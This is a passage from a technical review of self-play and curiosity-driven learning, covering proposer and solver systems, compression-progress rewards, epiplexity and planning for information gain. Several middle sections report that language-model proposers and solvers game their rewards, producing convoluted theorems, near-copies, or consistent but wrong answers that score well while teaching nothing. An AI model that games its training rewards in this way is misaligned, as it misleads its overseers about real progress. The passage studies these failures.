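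These systems also lack PowerPlay's guarantee that the solver can still solve every recorded task, because they keep whatever solver the training produces. Absolute Zero stores its valid tasks and uses them as examples for the proposer and to fill up training batches, but doesn't require that the solver still solve them. Forgetting need not be severe in practice. In the main run of Bailey and colleagues, the solver's success rate on a fixed set of theorems rose steadily, though it could still have lost the ability to prove some of them.

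The two systems also don't search for the simplest new task. The proposer samples tasks from the language model's probabilities, as adjusted by the rewards so far. The "zero" in both systems' names refers only to the questions used for further training; the models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. This starting knowledge affects the results, as Absolute Zero raised the average score of a model specialized in code by 10.2 points, but that of a general model of the same size by only 7.0.

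### How much the proposer's reward adds

A pretrained model can also write tasks without being rewarded for choosing them well. Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and *CompassPlay* (2026) all tested this. *CompassPlay* proposes a different reward and uses Absolute Zero for comparison. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Before self-play | Proposer not rewarded | Proposer rewarded for difficulty |
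|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, code and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics, smaller model | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics, larger model | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| *CompassPlay*, code | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

An unrewarded proposer achieved at least two thirds of the gain in every row except the second. In the last row, rewarding the proposer made no clear difference, though the unrewarded version was run only once. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer may not be the most important part of their system.

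The proposer's reward matters more in long runs. Bailey and colleagues tested a system whose proposer stayed fixed while the solver trained. The solver soon learned to solve most of the problems this proposer could write, which left fewer and fewer useful ones. The system ended up performing worse than versions with a trained proposer. But long training also gives the proposer time to find problems that earn a high reward and teach the solver little.

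### Artificially complicated theorems

Bailey and colleagues observed this with 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem still unsolved, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The reward for difficulty is 1 − s, except that it is zero if all attempts fail or if the invented theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The system multiplies this reward by a score that the judge, which they call the Guide, gives for clarity and relevance. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

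In a version without the Guide, the proposer began to produce many more theorems of suitable difficulty after the models had generated about 4 million outputs. But the theorems' conclusions, mostly the chains of alternatives already mentioned, grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the original set. The solver had more theorems to practise on than in the full system but solved fewer of the original ones. The reward for difficulty could not prevent this, because a convoluted theorem can have the same solve rate as a useful one.

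The Guide prevented this, but it relied on human taste. In a long trial run, the researchers read the invented theorems and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, since what makes a good intermediate step changes as the solver learns.

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem probably helped more than the Guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the original theorems. The full system's estimated final solve rate was about 7% higher than ordinary training's, and the system solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved. After 6.3 million outputs, the model had solved more of the original theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. However, people had supplied those theorems,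 so the proposer was inventing steps towards given problems rather than choosing its own direction.

### Loss of variety

A proposer that has found one rewarding question can earn the same reward again by changing a few words. R-Zero therefore groups the questions in a batch by how many words and phrases they share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of one question, each loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the average score in mathematics fell by 3.3 points. In Absolute Zero, scores fell by about 5 points in mathematics and 1 in code when the proposer was not shown earlier tasks.

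*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's penalty, while *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Comparing words catches only obvious repetition, because a question about apples and one about trains can share few words and still require the same calculation.

### Equal difficulty, unequal value

Two tasks with a solve rate of 1/2 may also train quite different abilities. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* argues that R-Zero's measure often poorly predicts whether a question will teach a model to use tools. A direct test is to train a copy of the solver on some invented tasks and measure how much it improves on chosen reference problems. *CompassPlay* reports that SOAR, a method of this kind, needed 16 extra training runs for each update of the proposer. In its reimplementation of SOAR, 20 updates took 109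 GPU-hours, while its own method took 95 GPU-hours for 200 updates.

*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement from gradients instead. The gradient for a task is a list of numbers that describes how the solver's error on a correct solution would change if each of its weights changed slightly. If the gradients for two tasks point in similar directions, a small training step on one task also reduces the error on the other. With g for the invented task and r for the reference problems, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

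reward = (g · r) / (|g| × |r|)

Suppose a network has only two weights and r is (1, 0). The proposer earns 3/5 = 0.6 for a task with gradient (3, 4) and nothing for one with gradient (0, 5), even if both have a solve rate of 1/2. It also earns 0.6 for a task with gradient (30, 40), so it cannot raise its reward just by making gradients larger. As before, it earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never solves.

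In the coding experiment, the reference consisted of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. All invented tasks still concerned Python programs. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, the new reward raised the average score by 1.5 points in code and 2.7 in mathematics. The mathematics result is less certain, because scores varied by about 2.9 points among only three runs. Also, only the new reward used information about mathematics problems. The experiment supports the idea that a small reference set can steer the invention of tasks towards a chosen ability, but someone still has to choose that ability.

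For theorem proving, *CompassPlay* used no outside reference. It showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match this gradient is to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible invented theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed, whereas the reward for difficulty alone had produced fewer than 1% since round 40. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a factor that falls as the wording of the two theorems becomes more similar. The system then solved as many theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each method was run only once.

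### When bad tasks enter training

A reward can discourage the proposer from writing bad tasks, but the solver may still train on any that get written. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters more to improve the reward or to keep bad tasks out of training. Their proposer writes Python programs with inputs, and the solver predicts the outputs. A filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, any proposal in a readable format enters training.

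They also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. The solver's accuracy was 14% at the start, and the table shows its accuracy after training.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | With filter | Without filter |
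|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Real output | not tested | 0.6% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |

All versions without the filter collapsed, for two reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum and its accuracy was close to zero. A solver rewarded for matching real outputs met more and more programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set, so it had no reliable answer to learn.

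A second experiment supports this explanation. It used a tiny language for calculations with whole numbers, in which every valid expression has exactly one result. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Rewarding real outputs is therefore enough to avoid collapse if the tasks cannot be ambiguous, but tasks in Python can be.

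Pu and colleagues then let some of the rejected tasks through, basing the rewards on agreement and claimed outputs. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted a fifth of the rejected tasks, but only 0.4% when it admitted two fifths. An early sign of trouble appeared at a twentieth, where the gap between agreement and real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. In another run, they used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted a twentieth of the rejected tasks. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter throughout. This is odd, because admitting a twentieth from the start did almost no harm.

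The results may help explain why R-Zero gets worse after several rounds. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the majority answers and found that 79% were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. The smaller model in the earlier table peaked at 49.1 points in mathematics after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. (These scores come from a separate analysis, so the peak differs slightly from the one in the table.) An even smaller model peaked after the first round. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may limit improvement, but did not show that they caused the decline. Majority voting need not be harmful in itself, since Pu and colleagues found that rewarding agreement worked well as long as the tasks had clear answers.

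The solver stopped improving even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals both passed the filter and were of suitable difficulty.

### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions a prover and a conjecturer, their names for the solver and the proposer, could keep spreading to new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a graph and link pairs of similar difficulty. Their main result rests on five assumptions:

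1. The system starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Given enough examples from any collection with known proofs, training produces a prover that masters all but a small share ε of it. To master a theorem is to prove it with probability at least p.
3. For every possible prover, the success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can list all neighbours of any theorem.
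5. The graph is infinite and well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed fraction 1/κ of the link ends in the set belong to links that lead out of it.

In each round, the conjecturer picks a theorem from the current collection and moves to a random neighbour. It keeps the neighbour if the prover's success rate on it is at least p/2. If p is 0.8, the prover succeeds on a neighbour of a mastered theorem at a rate of at least 0.4, so ten attempts will almost always find a proof. The system then trains the next prover on the theorems collected this way.

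Chen and Li prove that if ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover masters after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

Suppose every theorem has four neighbours and the links form no loops. A connected set of n theorems then has 4n link ends. Links inside the set account for 2n − 2 of these, and links that lead out account for the other 2n + 2, which is more than half, so κ = 2 and 1/(2κ²) = 1/8. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round. Starting from 100 equally likely theorems, it reaches about 2,400 after 20 rounds.

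If the theorems instead form an endless line, only two links lead out of any unbroken stretch. The fraction of links that lead out falls towards zero as the stretch grows, so the result guarantees nothing. Chen and Li's own example of neighbouring theorems, a family of problems about powers in a cyclic group, also fails the fifth assumption because it forms a finite ring.

The assumptions remove much of what makes mathematics hard. Under them, many steps lead out of every finite set of theorems, and no such step leads to a theorem that is much harder for the current prover. An important theorem that needs an entirely new idea may have no such gradual path to it. The second assumption also means that the prover never runs out of capacity, however varied its training collection becomes.

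The result also does not show that rewarding middling difficulty works. This conjecturer receives no reward and moves at random, and the system rejects theorems that are too hard but none that are too easy. The guarantee covers only the number of theorems. Each new prover trains on the latest collection and may forget earlier theorems, so scope growth does not follow. For any fixed chance of failure per round, the guarantee eventually lapses, because these chances add up. In the worst case, the number of starting samples needed for each surviving theorem also grows exponentially, reaching about 170 after 100 rounds when ε is 5%.

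Chen and Li are more concerned about variety. A prover could master exponentially many theorems that are all increasingly complicated arithmetic, so they also count the theorems within a few links of those it has mastered. Two provers may each know six theorems, but the one whose theorems lie in two separate regions can reach more new ones. When choosing among a theorem's neighbours, their improved conjecturer favours those from which random walks spread widely and overlap little. Because it considers the neighbours of only one theorem at a time, it may still miss a distant region that would add more variety.

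## Does the supply of new problems or of progress run out?

Chen and Li assume an infinite supply of theorems and a prover that never runs out of capacity. PowerPlay and the compression theory make no such assumptions, so whether their tasks and rewards can keep coming depends on how much the solver can store and what the system accepts as an improvement.

### PowerPlay with fixed storage

Variant I of PowerPlay, in which each new solver must still solve every recorded task, must eventually stop adding tasks if the solver's storage is fixed. No solver can appear twice, because each one fails the task recorded right after it, and all later solvers can do that task. Storage of n bits can hold only 2^n different solvers, including the starting one, and each round requires a new one, so the system can complete at most 2^n − 1 rounds. After its last round, it keeps searching but never finds a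 candidate that passes.

The proof requires the whole solver, including any notes it keeps from one task to the next, to fit into the n bits. Success must also depend only on the solver and the task, not on chance. Speed-ups count towards the limit too.

Some systems can reach the limit. Suppose the solver stores an n-bit number and prints it, and task k is to print a number of at least k. The solver starts at 0, and each round raises its number by one. The old solver fails the new task, and the new solver passes both it and all the earlier ones. With three bits, the system records seven tasks and stops at binary 111. With 5,000 bits, it could go on for longer than any computer will ever run while doing nothing but counting.

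Most lists would end much sooner. Each recorded task rules out every solver that fails it, so fewer and fewer solvers remain. In the counting example, each task rules out just one more solver. If each task instead ruled out half of the remaining solvers, only one 5,000-bit solver would remain after 5,000 tasks. This is one reason to expect, as Schmidhuber does, that it gets harder to find new tasks that a solver can learn without forgetting old ones. He compares this to people, who find it harder to learn truly new behaviour after the rapid exploration of infancy.

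The bound is too large to matter in practice. If each of the 1,120 connections in the photograph experiment takes 32 bits, the network has 35,840 bits, and the bound is a number with almost 10,800 digits. The eight-hour run recorded only 67 tasks.

A run can also become finite by accident. A single task with a size limit restricts all later solvers, so the run is finite even if someone keeps adding memory to the machine.

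### Storage that grows

If the storage can grow, an endless list of tasks is easy to produce, because each new task can have its own number and its own piece of code. In the simple version that Schmidhuber describes, the solution to each new task must produce an output that differs from all earlier ones. Code that prints the task's number always does this.

Limited storage would eventually end such a series of trivial tasks. Schmidhuber also expects tasks that partly reuse old code to often be easier to find, even for solvers with potentially unlimited storage.

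Whether he is right depends mainly on the lengths of the competing candidates, because each extra bit doubles the search time. Suppose that all candidates run for the same time, that one adding separate code takes 20 bits, and that one building on old code takes 12 bits plus the address of that code. If the system has stored 100 pieces of code, an address takes about 7 bits, so reuse takes 19 bits and the search finds it first. With 1,000 pieces, an address takes about 10 bits, so reuse takes 22 and the search finds the separate code first. If separate code took 40 bits instead of 20, the search would find reuse first until the system had stored about 270 million pieces.

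The trivial task has an advantage in this search because a candidate can invent it with the same few instructions in every round (take the next free number and add code that prints it), so the candidate never gets longer. Since candidates can read and run earlier ones, one that simply repeats an earlier one may be among the shortest. Schmidhuber suggests giving more weight to candidates that have succeeded, in case future successes resemble past ones. This would help a system that had found a good way to reuse code, but it would also make a system that had found the trivial trick more likely to keep using it.

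A designer can make reuse more likely by choosing a language that gives useful routines short names, or by excluding tasks that pair an arbitrary number with an arbitrary answer. Schmidhuber's reply is therefore plausible for some languages and task spaces but wrong for others. The published experiments cannot show how common each case is, because they used networks of fixed size.

### Two solvers that take turns

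Variant II includes the solver's length in its cost, but in the earlier example this penalty was too small to rule out adding table entries. A solved task lowered the cost by 1,400 and a failed one raised it by 1,000, a difference of 2,400. Each extra bit raised the cost by only 1, so a 30-bit table entry that solved one more task would still have lowered the total.

Variant II also allows old solvers to return, so the proof that a fixed-size system must stop no longer applies. Two solvers are enough for an endless run. Suppose solver *a* always answers 0, while solver *b* always answers 1 and is one unit longer. Each unsolved task carries a penalty of two units, and a solved task carries none. Each new task uses a new question, and the required answer is alternately 1 and 0.

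| Round | New task | Cost of *a* | Cost of *b* | Solver adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question 1, answer 1 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 0 = 11 | *b* |
| 2 | question 2, answer 0 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 | *a* |
| 3 | question 3, answer 1 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 11 + 2 = 13 | *b* |
| 4 | question 4, answer 0 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 11 + 4 = 15 | *a* |

Every switch saves one unit, and this continues forever. In odd rounds, *b* solves one more task than *a*, which saves two units, but its extra length adds one back. In even rounds, both solve the same number of tasks and *a* is one unit shorter. As long as the required minimum saving is below one unit, the system accepts every switch.

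After 1,000 rounds, the list contains 1,000 tasks, and the current solver can do 500 of them. A solver that answered 1 to odd questions and 0 to even ones would get them all right and save far more. But the system takes the first change that saves enough, and returning to a stored solver takes very little searching.

In the table, the cost of the adopted solver rises by one unit per round, which might alert the designer. With the earlier numbers for Variant II, this warning disappears. If *b* is 1,200 bits longer than *a*, each switch saves 1,200 and the total cost falls by 200 in every round. By its own measure, the system then improves steadily forever, although there is neither scope growth nor content growth.

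The designer can block all such pairs by requiring each change to save more than half of what a solved task is worth. But this would also block most useful simplifications of the solver, which save much less.

### The total reward for compression progress

The total reward for shortening the description of a fixed record is limited. Let C₀ be the length of the first description, C₁ the length after one improvement, and so on up to Cₙ. The rewards C₀ − C₁, C₁ − C₂ and so on add up to C₀ − Cₙ, because the intermediate lengths cancel. Schmidhuber notes that Cₙ cannot fall below the length of the shortest program that outputs the record.

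For example, an agent that stores a million bits uncompressed can earn at most a million bits of reward from them, however long it studies them. It can earn almost that much if they are binary digits of π, and almost nothing if they are coin flips. The limit applies only if the agent also loses reward when its compressor gets worse. Otherwise it could earn reward forever by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same rule.

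When the record grows, the lengths no longer cancel. In the earlier example with three screens, the description had 1,540 bits at the end of day 1. On day 2 the old compressor needed 3,040 bits, because new data had come in. The difference of 1,500 bits is what the new data cost on arrival. Over all days,

total reward = cost of all data on arrival − final description length

The data took 2,020 bits to describe on arrival on day 1, 1,500 on day 2 and 1,000 on day 3, or 4,520 in total. The final description was 3,110 bits long. The difference of 1,410 bits equals the sum of the rewards from the first two days, 480 and 930.

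The total reward can grow without limit only if the agent keeps receiving data that take many bits to encode at first and fewer once it has learned their patterns. Coin flips bring no reward because the agent can never compress them, and neither do familiar patterns, which it already compresses well. In Schmidhuber's world of coloured boxes, every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn. If each pattern saves 100 bits, then 1,000 boxes bring a reward of 100,000 bits, and the agent can continue for as long as there are boxes. In a world where such patterns are harder to find, a long gap without reward need not mean that progress is over. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study when an agent can predict further progress from past experience.

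### A total that depends on the programming language

Even an endless stream of reward need not come from patterns in the data. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a case where the total reward is infinite in one programming language and finite in another.

Their ideal learner always finds the shortest descriptions, so no computer could run it. It can use any string of bits as its model. A model's total description length is the length of its own shortest description plus the length of the shortest description of the record, given the model. After each observation, the learner switches to the model with the smallest total for the record so far, or keeps its current one if no other total is smaller. The reward is the number of bits saved by switching.

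Viteri and colleagues start with a standard language and modify it in two ways. In both new languages, every old program still works but needs a fixed prefix, which we take to be 5 bits long. They also add some very short programs:

- In the language with cheap copying, the one-bit program 0 copies the model, provided the model is not empty.
- In the language with a cheap empty model, the program 0 outputs an empty string, and copying the model takes the two-bit program 10.

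Suppose that in the original language, the shortest description of the record is 100 bits long and describing the record through a model never saves more than 3 bits.

| Model | Cost with cheap copying | Cost with a cheap empty model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole record | 5 + 100 + 1 = 106 | 5 + 100 + 2 = 107 |
| Empty string | at least 107 | 1 + 5 + 100 = 106 |
| Anything else | at least 107 | at least 107 |

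If the scoring of models favors copying, the best model is always a copy of the whole record. Each new observation lengthens the record, so the learner replaces its old copy and earns at least one bit of reward. The total reward is therefore infinite. If the scoring favors the empty model, the empty string is always best. The learner may earn a reward for dropping its initial model, but it earns nothing after that.

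The agent's observations make no difference. The environment that Viteri and colleagues use has two buttons and repeats the first observation forever. An agent that always pressed the same button would see nothing new after the first step, but it would still collect reward at every step if copying took few resources.

Theorists usually ignore the fixed number of bits that a change of language can add. These bits matter here because the learner can gain one at every step, so the total can be infinite. Both languages are artificial, and Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the second deliberately. A practical compressor may not behave like either. Even so, a designer who sees steady reward cannot conclude from the total alone that the agent is still discovering anything. Viteri and colleagues also prove that an agent can earn the highest possible total without finding out which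 of two worlds it is in.

### Content growth in a closed system

As with the millionth solver in the first section, one can reproduce any state of a deterministic system without outside input from its rules, its starting state and the number of steps t. Only t gets longer as time passes. It takes about log₂ t bits, plus about 2 log₂ log₂ t bits to mark where it ends. With K for Kolmogorov complexity, *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* gives a bound that for a closed system amounts to

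K(state after t steps) ≤ K(rules) + K(starting state) + K(t) + a constant

A computer running a trillion steps per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed about 2^99 steps by now. Its state would contain at most about 110 more bits of information than the program it started with. The same limit applies to any solver within that state, even if the solver's code fills a large disk.

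The paper also proves a converse for systems that never repeat a state. Given a state, a program can run the system from the start and count the steps, t, until that state appears. So t cannot be much more complex than the state, and the two complexities always stay within a constant of each other. The state's complexity eventually exceeds any limit, but it drops whenever t is a simple number such as 2^90.

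In every endless run of PowerPlay's Variant I, the solvers' content grows without limit, though perhaps slowly. No solver appears twice, and only finitely many strings have descriptions of N bits or less, so from some point on every solver's shortest description is longer than N bits. This holds for every N and every kind of solver.

The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* examines how rising Kolmogorov complexity relates to rising intelligence, given that random noise has the highest complexity. A planet's future ecology may be implicit in a single strand of RNA in a tidal pool, but the ecology can accomplish far more in a given time than the strand can.

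*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) nevertheless cites limits of this kind in arguing that a language model does not improve merely by learning to match its own output. The paper leaves open the possibility of self-improvement through a process that proposes changes and judges them by a standard other than matching current output. PowerPlay's acceptance test is such a standard, and a PowerPlay solver can keep learning new tasks even though its information content grows only logarithmically.

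### Learners with limited computing time

The logarithmic bound does not include the time needed to compute the solver from its short description. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, using a fairly simple training program, and its weights take up megabytes. The training program and a record of its random choices could reproduce those weights, but only by repeating thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips. A player who has to move within a minute has no time for this and needs the weights themselves.

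*From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore builds a time limit into the definition of information. Let X be the data and T the number of steps allowed. Consider all programs P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible data of that size and also generate samples. The best program is the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to state the data given the program. This sum is the familiar description length, restricted to models that run fast enough. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the sum. The second term for that program is the data's time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random to an observer with this much time.

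One of the paper's theorems shows that deterministic computation can greatly increase the total of the two. It concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns 256 random bits into a million. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus roughly the length of the generator. But if the generator is secure, an observer with limited time who does not know the seed needs almost a million bits to describe the output. (The theorem assumes that secure generators exist.)

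However, all of this increase is time-bounded entropy. The epiplexity stays nearly constant, so a solver would learn nothing from the million bits.

Computation can also produce learnable structure, as the team found in an experiment with cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule determined each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so a rule takes only 8 bits to state. The team ran three of them for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

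| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | finished almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | none | high | low |
| 54 | slow but continuing | medium | high |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern that is easy to compute backwards. The paper advises anyone who generates training data to avoid computations that are quick to undo, because they create little new information for the learner.

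Cowsik and colleagues used epiplexity to check whether their program-writing network was running out of useful material. For each of several stages in the network's training, they collected programs from 16 points up to that stage and trained a new small network to predict the programs' output, always using the same amount of training data. They estimated epiplexity as the extra loss that the new network accumulated before its loss settled. This estimate is close to zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

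The estimate rose steadily as the team drew programs from longer periods, so later programs added structure instead of repeating earlier material. The team tested only small networks, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and for a limited time. The programs could also read random input, so the system was not strictly closed.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* does not prove that a closed system can keep supplying structure at such a rate. It proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof gives no example of such data, and the paper calls this amount of structure very modest compared with what some natural data seem to contain. The learner's size is also a limit, because a network of n bits can hold at most n bits of structure.

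## Can an agent tell in advance which problems will repay effort?

Even in a world full of learnable structure, an agent may learn little if it works on the wrong problems. Compression progress cannot directly guide its choice, because the agent finds out how many bits it saves only after training on the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber see the same weakness in information gain and learning progress. All three measure what a system has already learned, but a system that invents its own problems has to commit its effort before it knows the outcome. Training on everything and keeping what worked would take far too much computation.

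PowerPlay doesn't have to predict which problems will be worth the effort, because it accepts a task only once it has found the solution. Schmidhuber settled for this greedy rule because planning ahead takes more computation.

### The price of planning ahead

How should an agent act if it wants to learn as much as possible about its surroundings before its time runs out? Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give an exact answer for an agent that measures learning by information gain. They define the value of an action with τ steps left as

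value(action, τ) = expected gain from the action + average value of the best next action with τ − 1 steps left

where the average runs over everything the agent might observe after acting. They call this the curiosity Q-value, and prove that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value gains the most information on average over its life.

To compute the value, the agent has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, every action after that, and so on. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of cases by 40. Looking five steps ahead means considering about 100 million cases, and looking ten steps ahead means about 10^16. At a billion cases per second, ten steps would take four months and eleven would take 13 years.

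Treating each gain as an ordinary reward does not solve the problem. Suppose some observations push the agent's beliefs one way and later ones push them part of the way back. Each push counts as a gain, so the gains can add up to much more than the distance between the agent's first and last beliefs. Sun and colleagues show that the gains add up correctly only when averaged over observations the agent has not yet made.

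They also describe a method that needs less computation, in which the agent plans as if its knowledge would stay fixed. Within one plan, it therefore counts the tenth try of an action as bringing as much information as the first. The agent then takes one real step, updates its knowledge and makes a new plan. The time needed to compute each plan grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. The error in the values is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of times the agent has tried its least-tried action. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the approximation eventually becomes as accurate as one likes, but the guarantee is weakest at the start, when the agent knows least.

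In their experiment, a corridor of 50 states connected two clusters of five states each. Each move in the corridor always had the same result, while moves inside the clusters had random results. An agent that used the immediate gain as an ordinary reward never left the first cluster, because it soon had nothing left to learn in the corridor and did not discover that there was more to learn beyond it. An agent that moved at random wandered in the corridor. The planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, especially early on. An agent that always took the action with the highest expected immediate gain also crossed the corridor, but learned more slowly. These results describe one typical run of 4,000 steps in a world with only 60 states.

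### A curve of shortest descriptions

An agent could also try to learn from experience which problems bring progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is hard. What the agent finds interesting changes as it learns, so its old examples go out of date. New examples are slow to collect, since the agent may have to complete a whole training phase to find out how much it learned from one task. And when it trains on many items at once, it can hardly tell which of them helped.

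One approach is to examine whether past progress on a problem reveals anything about future progress. The main tool is a curve that gives, for a string x and each time limit r, the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. When r is very small, the shortest program that is fast enough simply contains x. As r increases, shorter programs may become fast enough, and the curve drops. It never rises, and it ends at the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

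The length of the shortest program that prints the first million binary digits of π depends on the time limit. If the program only has time to copy out stored digits, it must be about a million bits long. Once it has time to calculate the digits, it can be short. For a million coin flips, the shortest program will almost certainly be about a million bits long however much time is allowed.

An agent rarely meets a string in isolation, so x consists of everything the agent knows, in compressed form, followed by the new item. The new item may be noise, which adds only its own length. It may contain a pattern of its own, which saves some bits within that item. It may also fit with what the agent already knows. For example, a table of the Moon's positions could shorten an old record of the tides. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this last case the most interesting, and the curve covers it because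 it measures old and new data together.

They suggest interpreting machine learning in the same way. Running time could stand for training steps, or for the number of reasoning steps a language model writes before it answers. Finding a rule that explains many examples at once shortens a network's total description, while memorizing data does not.

The ideal curve shows what the best program could do in a given time, but real learners also have to find that program. For the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, the ideal curve drops almost at once, but a learner that does not know the seed cannot tell the output from noise, however long it trains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the ideal curve, which may be reasonable for some data but not for data like this.

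### Counting time in Busy Beavers

Their theorem concerns the gap since the curve's last drop, measured in bits on a time scale based on the Busy Beaver function. BB(k) is the largest number of steps taken by any k-bit program that eventually halts. Mark k on the scale is the time BB(k). If the curve last dropped at mark 100 and the agent has looked as far as mark 103, the gap is 3 bits.

No algorithm can compute BB(k) for every k. Anyone who knew BB(k) could run a k-bit program for that many steps to find out whether it ever halts. BB(k) also grows faster than any function a program can compute. For Turing machines, a simple theoretical type of computer, the corresponding maximum is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five.

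Herrmann and Schmidhuber use this scale because it makes the result nearly independent of the computer and connects running time with structure. Even a machine a million times slower would hardly shift the marks. A theorem from algorithmic statistics implies that a drop at mark m corresponds to a description that uses about m bits for rules and the rest for details the rules leave open.

### Two to the minus the gap

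This connection lets the agent estimate the chance of another drop by counting strings. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, and its best description so far takes 500, with 100 for the rules and 400 for the details. The details can take 2^400 different values, so about 2^400 strings fit if the curve never drops again. Suppose the agent has looked up to mark 103 without finding another drop. If a drop is still to come, its rules take at least 103 bits and the whole description takes fewer than 500. That leaves fewer than 397 bits for the details, so only about 2^397 strings fit. If all strings of this length are equally likely, the chance of another drop is about 2^397 / 2^400, or one in eight.

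The general result is

chance of another drop ≈ 2^(−gap)

For a gap of 3 this gives 1/8, and for a gap of 20 about one in a million. Looking three marks further finds about seven eighths of the drops that will ever come. Exceptions are rare but do exist, since every permissible curve has some string that follows it, including curves that stay flat for a very long time and then plunge.

The theorem's estimate of the chance, 2^(−gap), may be off by a factor that grows like some fixed power of the string's length. If that factor were 1,000 for a string of 1,000 bits, the estimate for a gap of 3 would be uninformative, and a chance estimated at one in a million could be one in a thousand. For a gap of 100, the chance would still be negligible. The theorem therefore supports giving up after a very long time without a result, but it doesn't help an agent compare gaps of 3 and 5.

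### Three assumptions about the world

How likely the agent is to meet each string depends on the kind of world it lives in, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe by a prior. They compare three:

- The length prior is the chance of producing the string by typing random bits. All strings of the same length are equally likely, as in the count above.
- The algorithmic prior is the chance of producing it by typing a random program that prints it. Strings with short descriptions are more likely.
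- The speed prior also penalizes running time, so that a program that takes twice as long counts half as much.

Suppose the 1,000-bit string last dropped at mark 100, to 500 bits, and the agent has now looked as far as mark 200.

| | Length prior | Algorithmic prior | Speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another drop | about 2^-100 | about 300 times as high | almost exactly 0 |
| Average saving if there is one | 2 bits | 150 bits | 150 bits |
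| Expected saving overall | about 2^-99 bits | about 22,000 times as high | almost exactly 0 |

The ratios between the first two columns depend on how much room is left, which is the length of the current description minus the mark the agent has reached. Here that is 500 − 200 = 300 bits. With d for this room, the algorithmic prior makes another drop about d − 1 times as likely and the expected saving about d(d − 1)/4 times as large. The first ratio grows in proportion to the room and the second with its square. (Both formulas assume plenty of room and a gap much larger than the logarithm of the string's length.)

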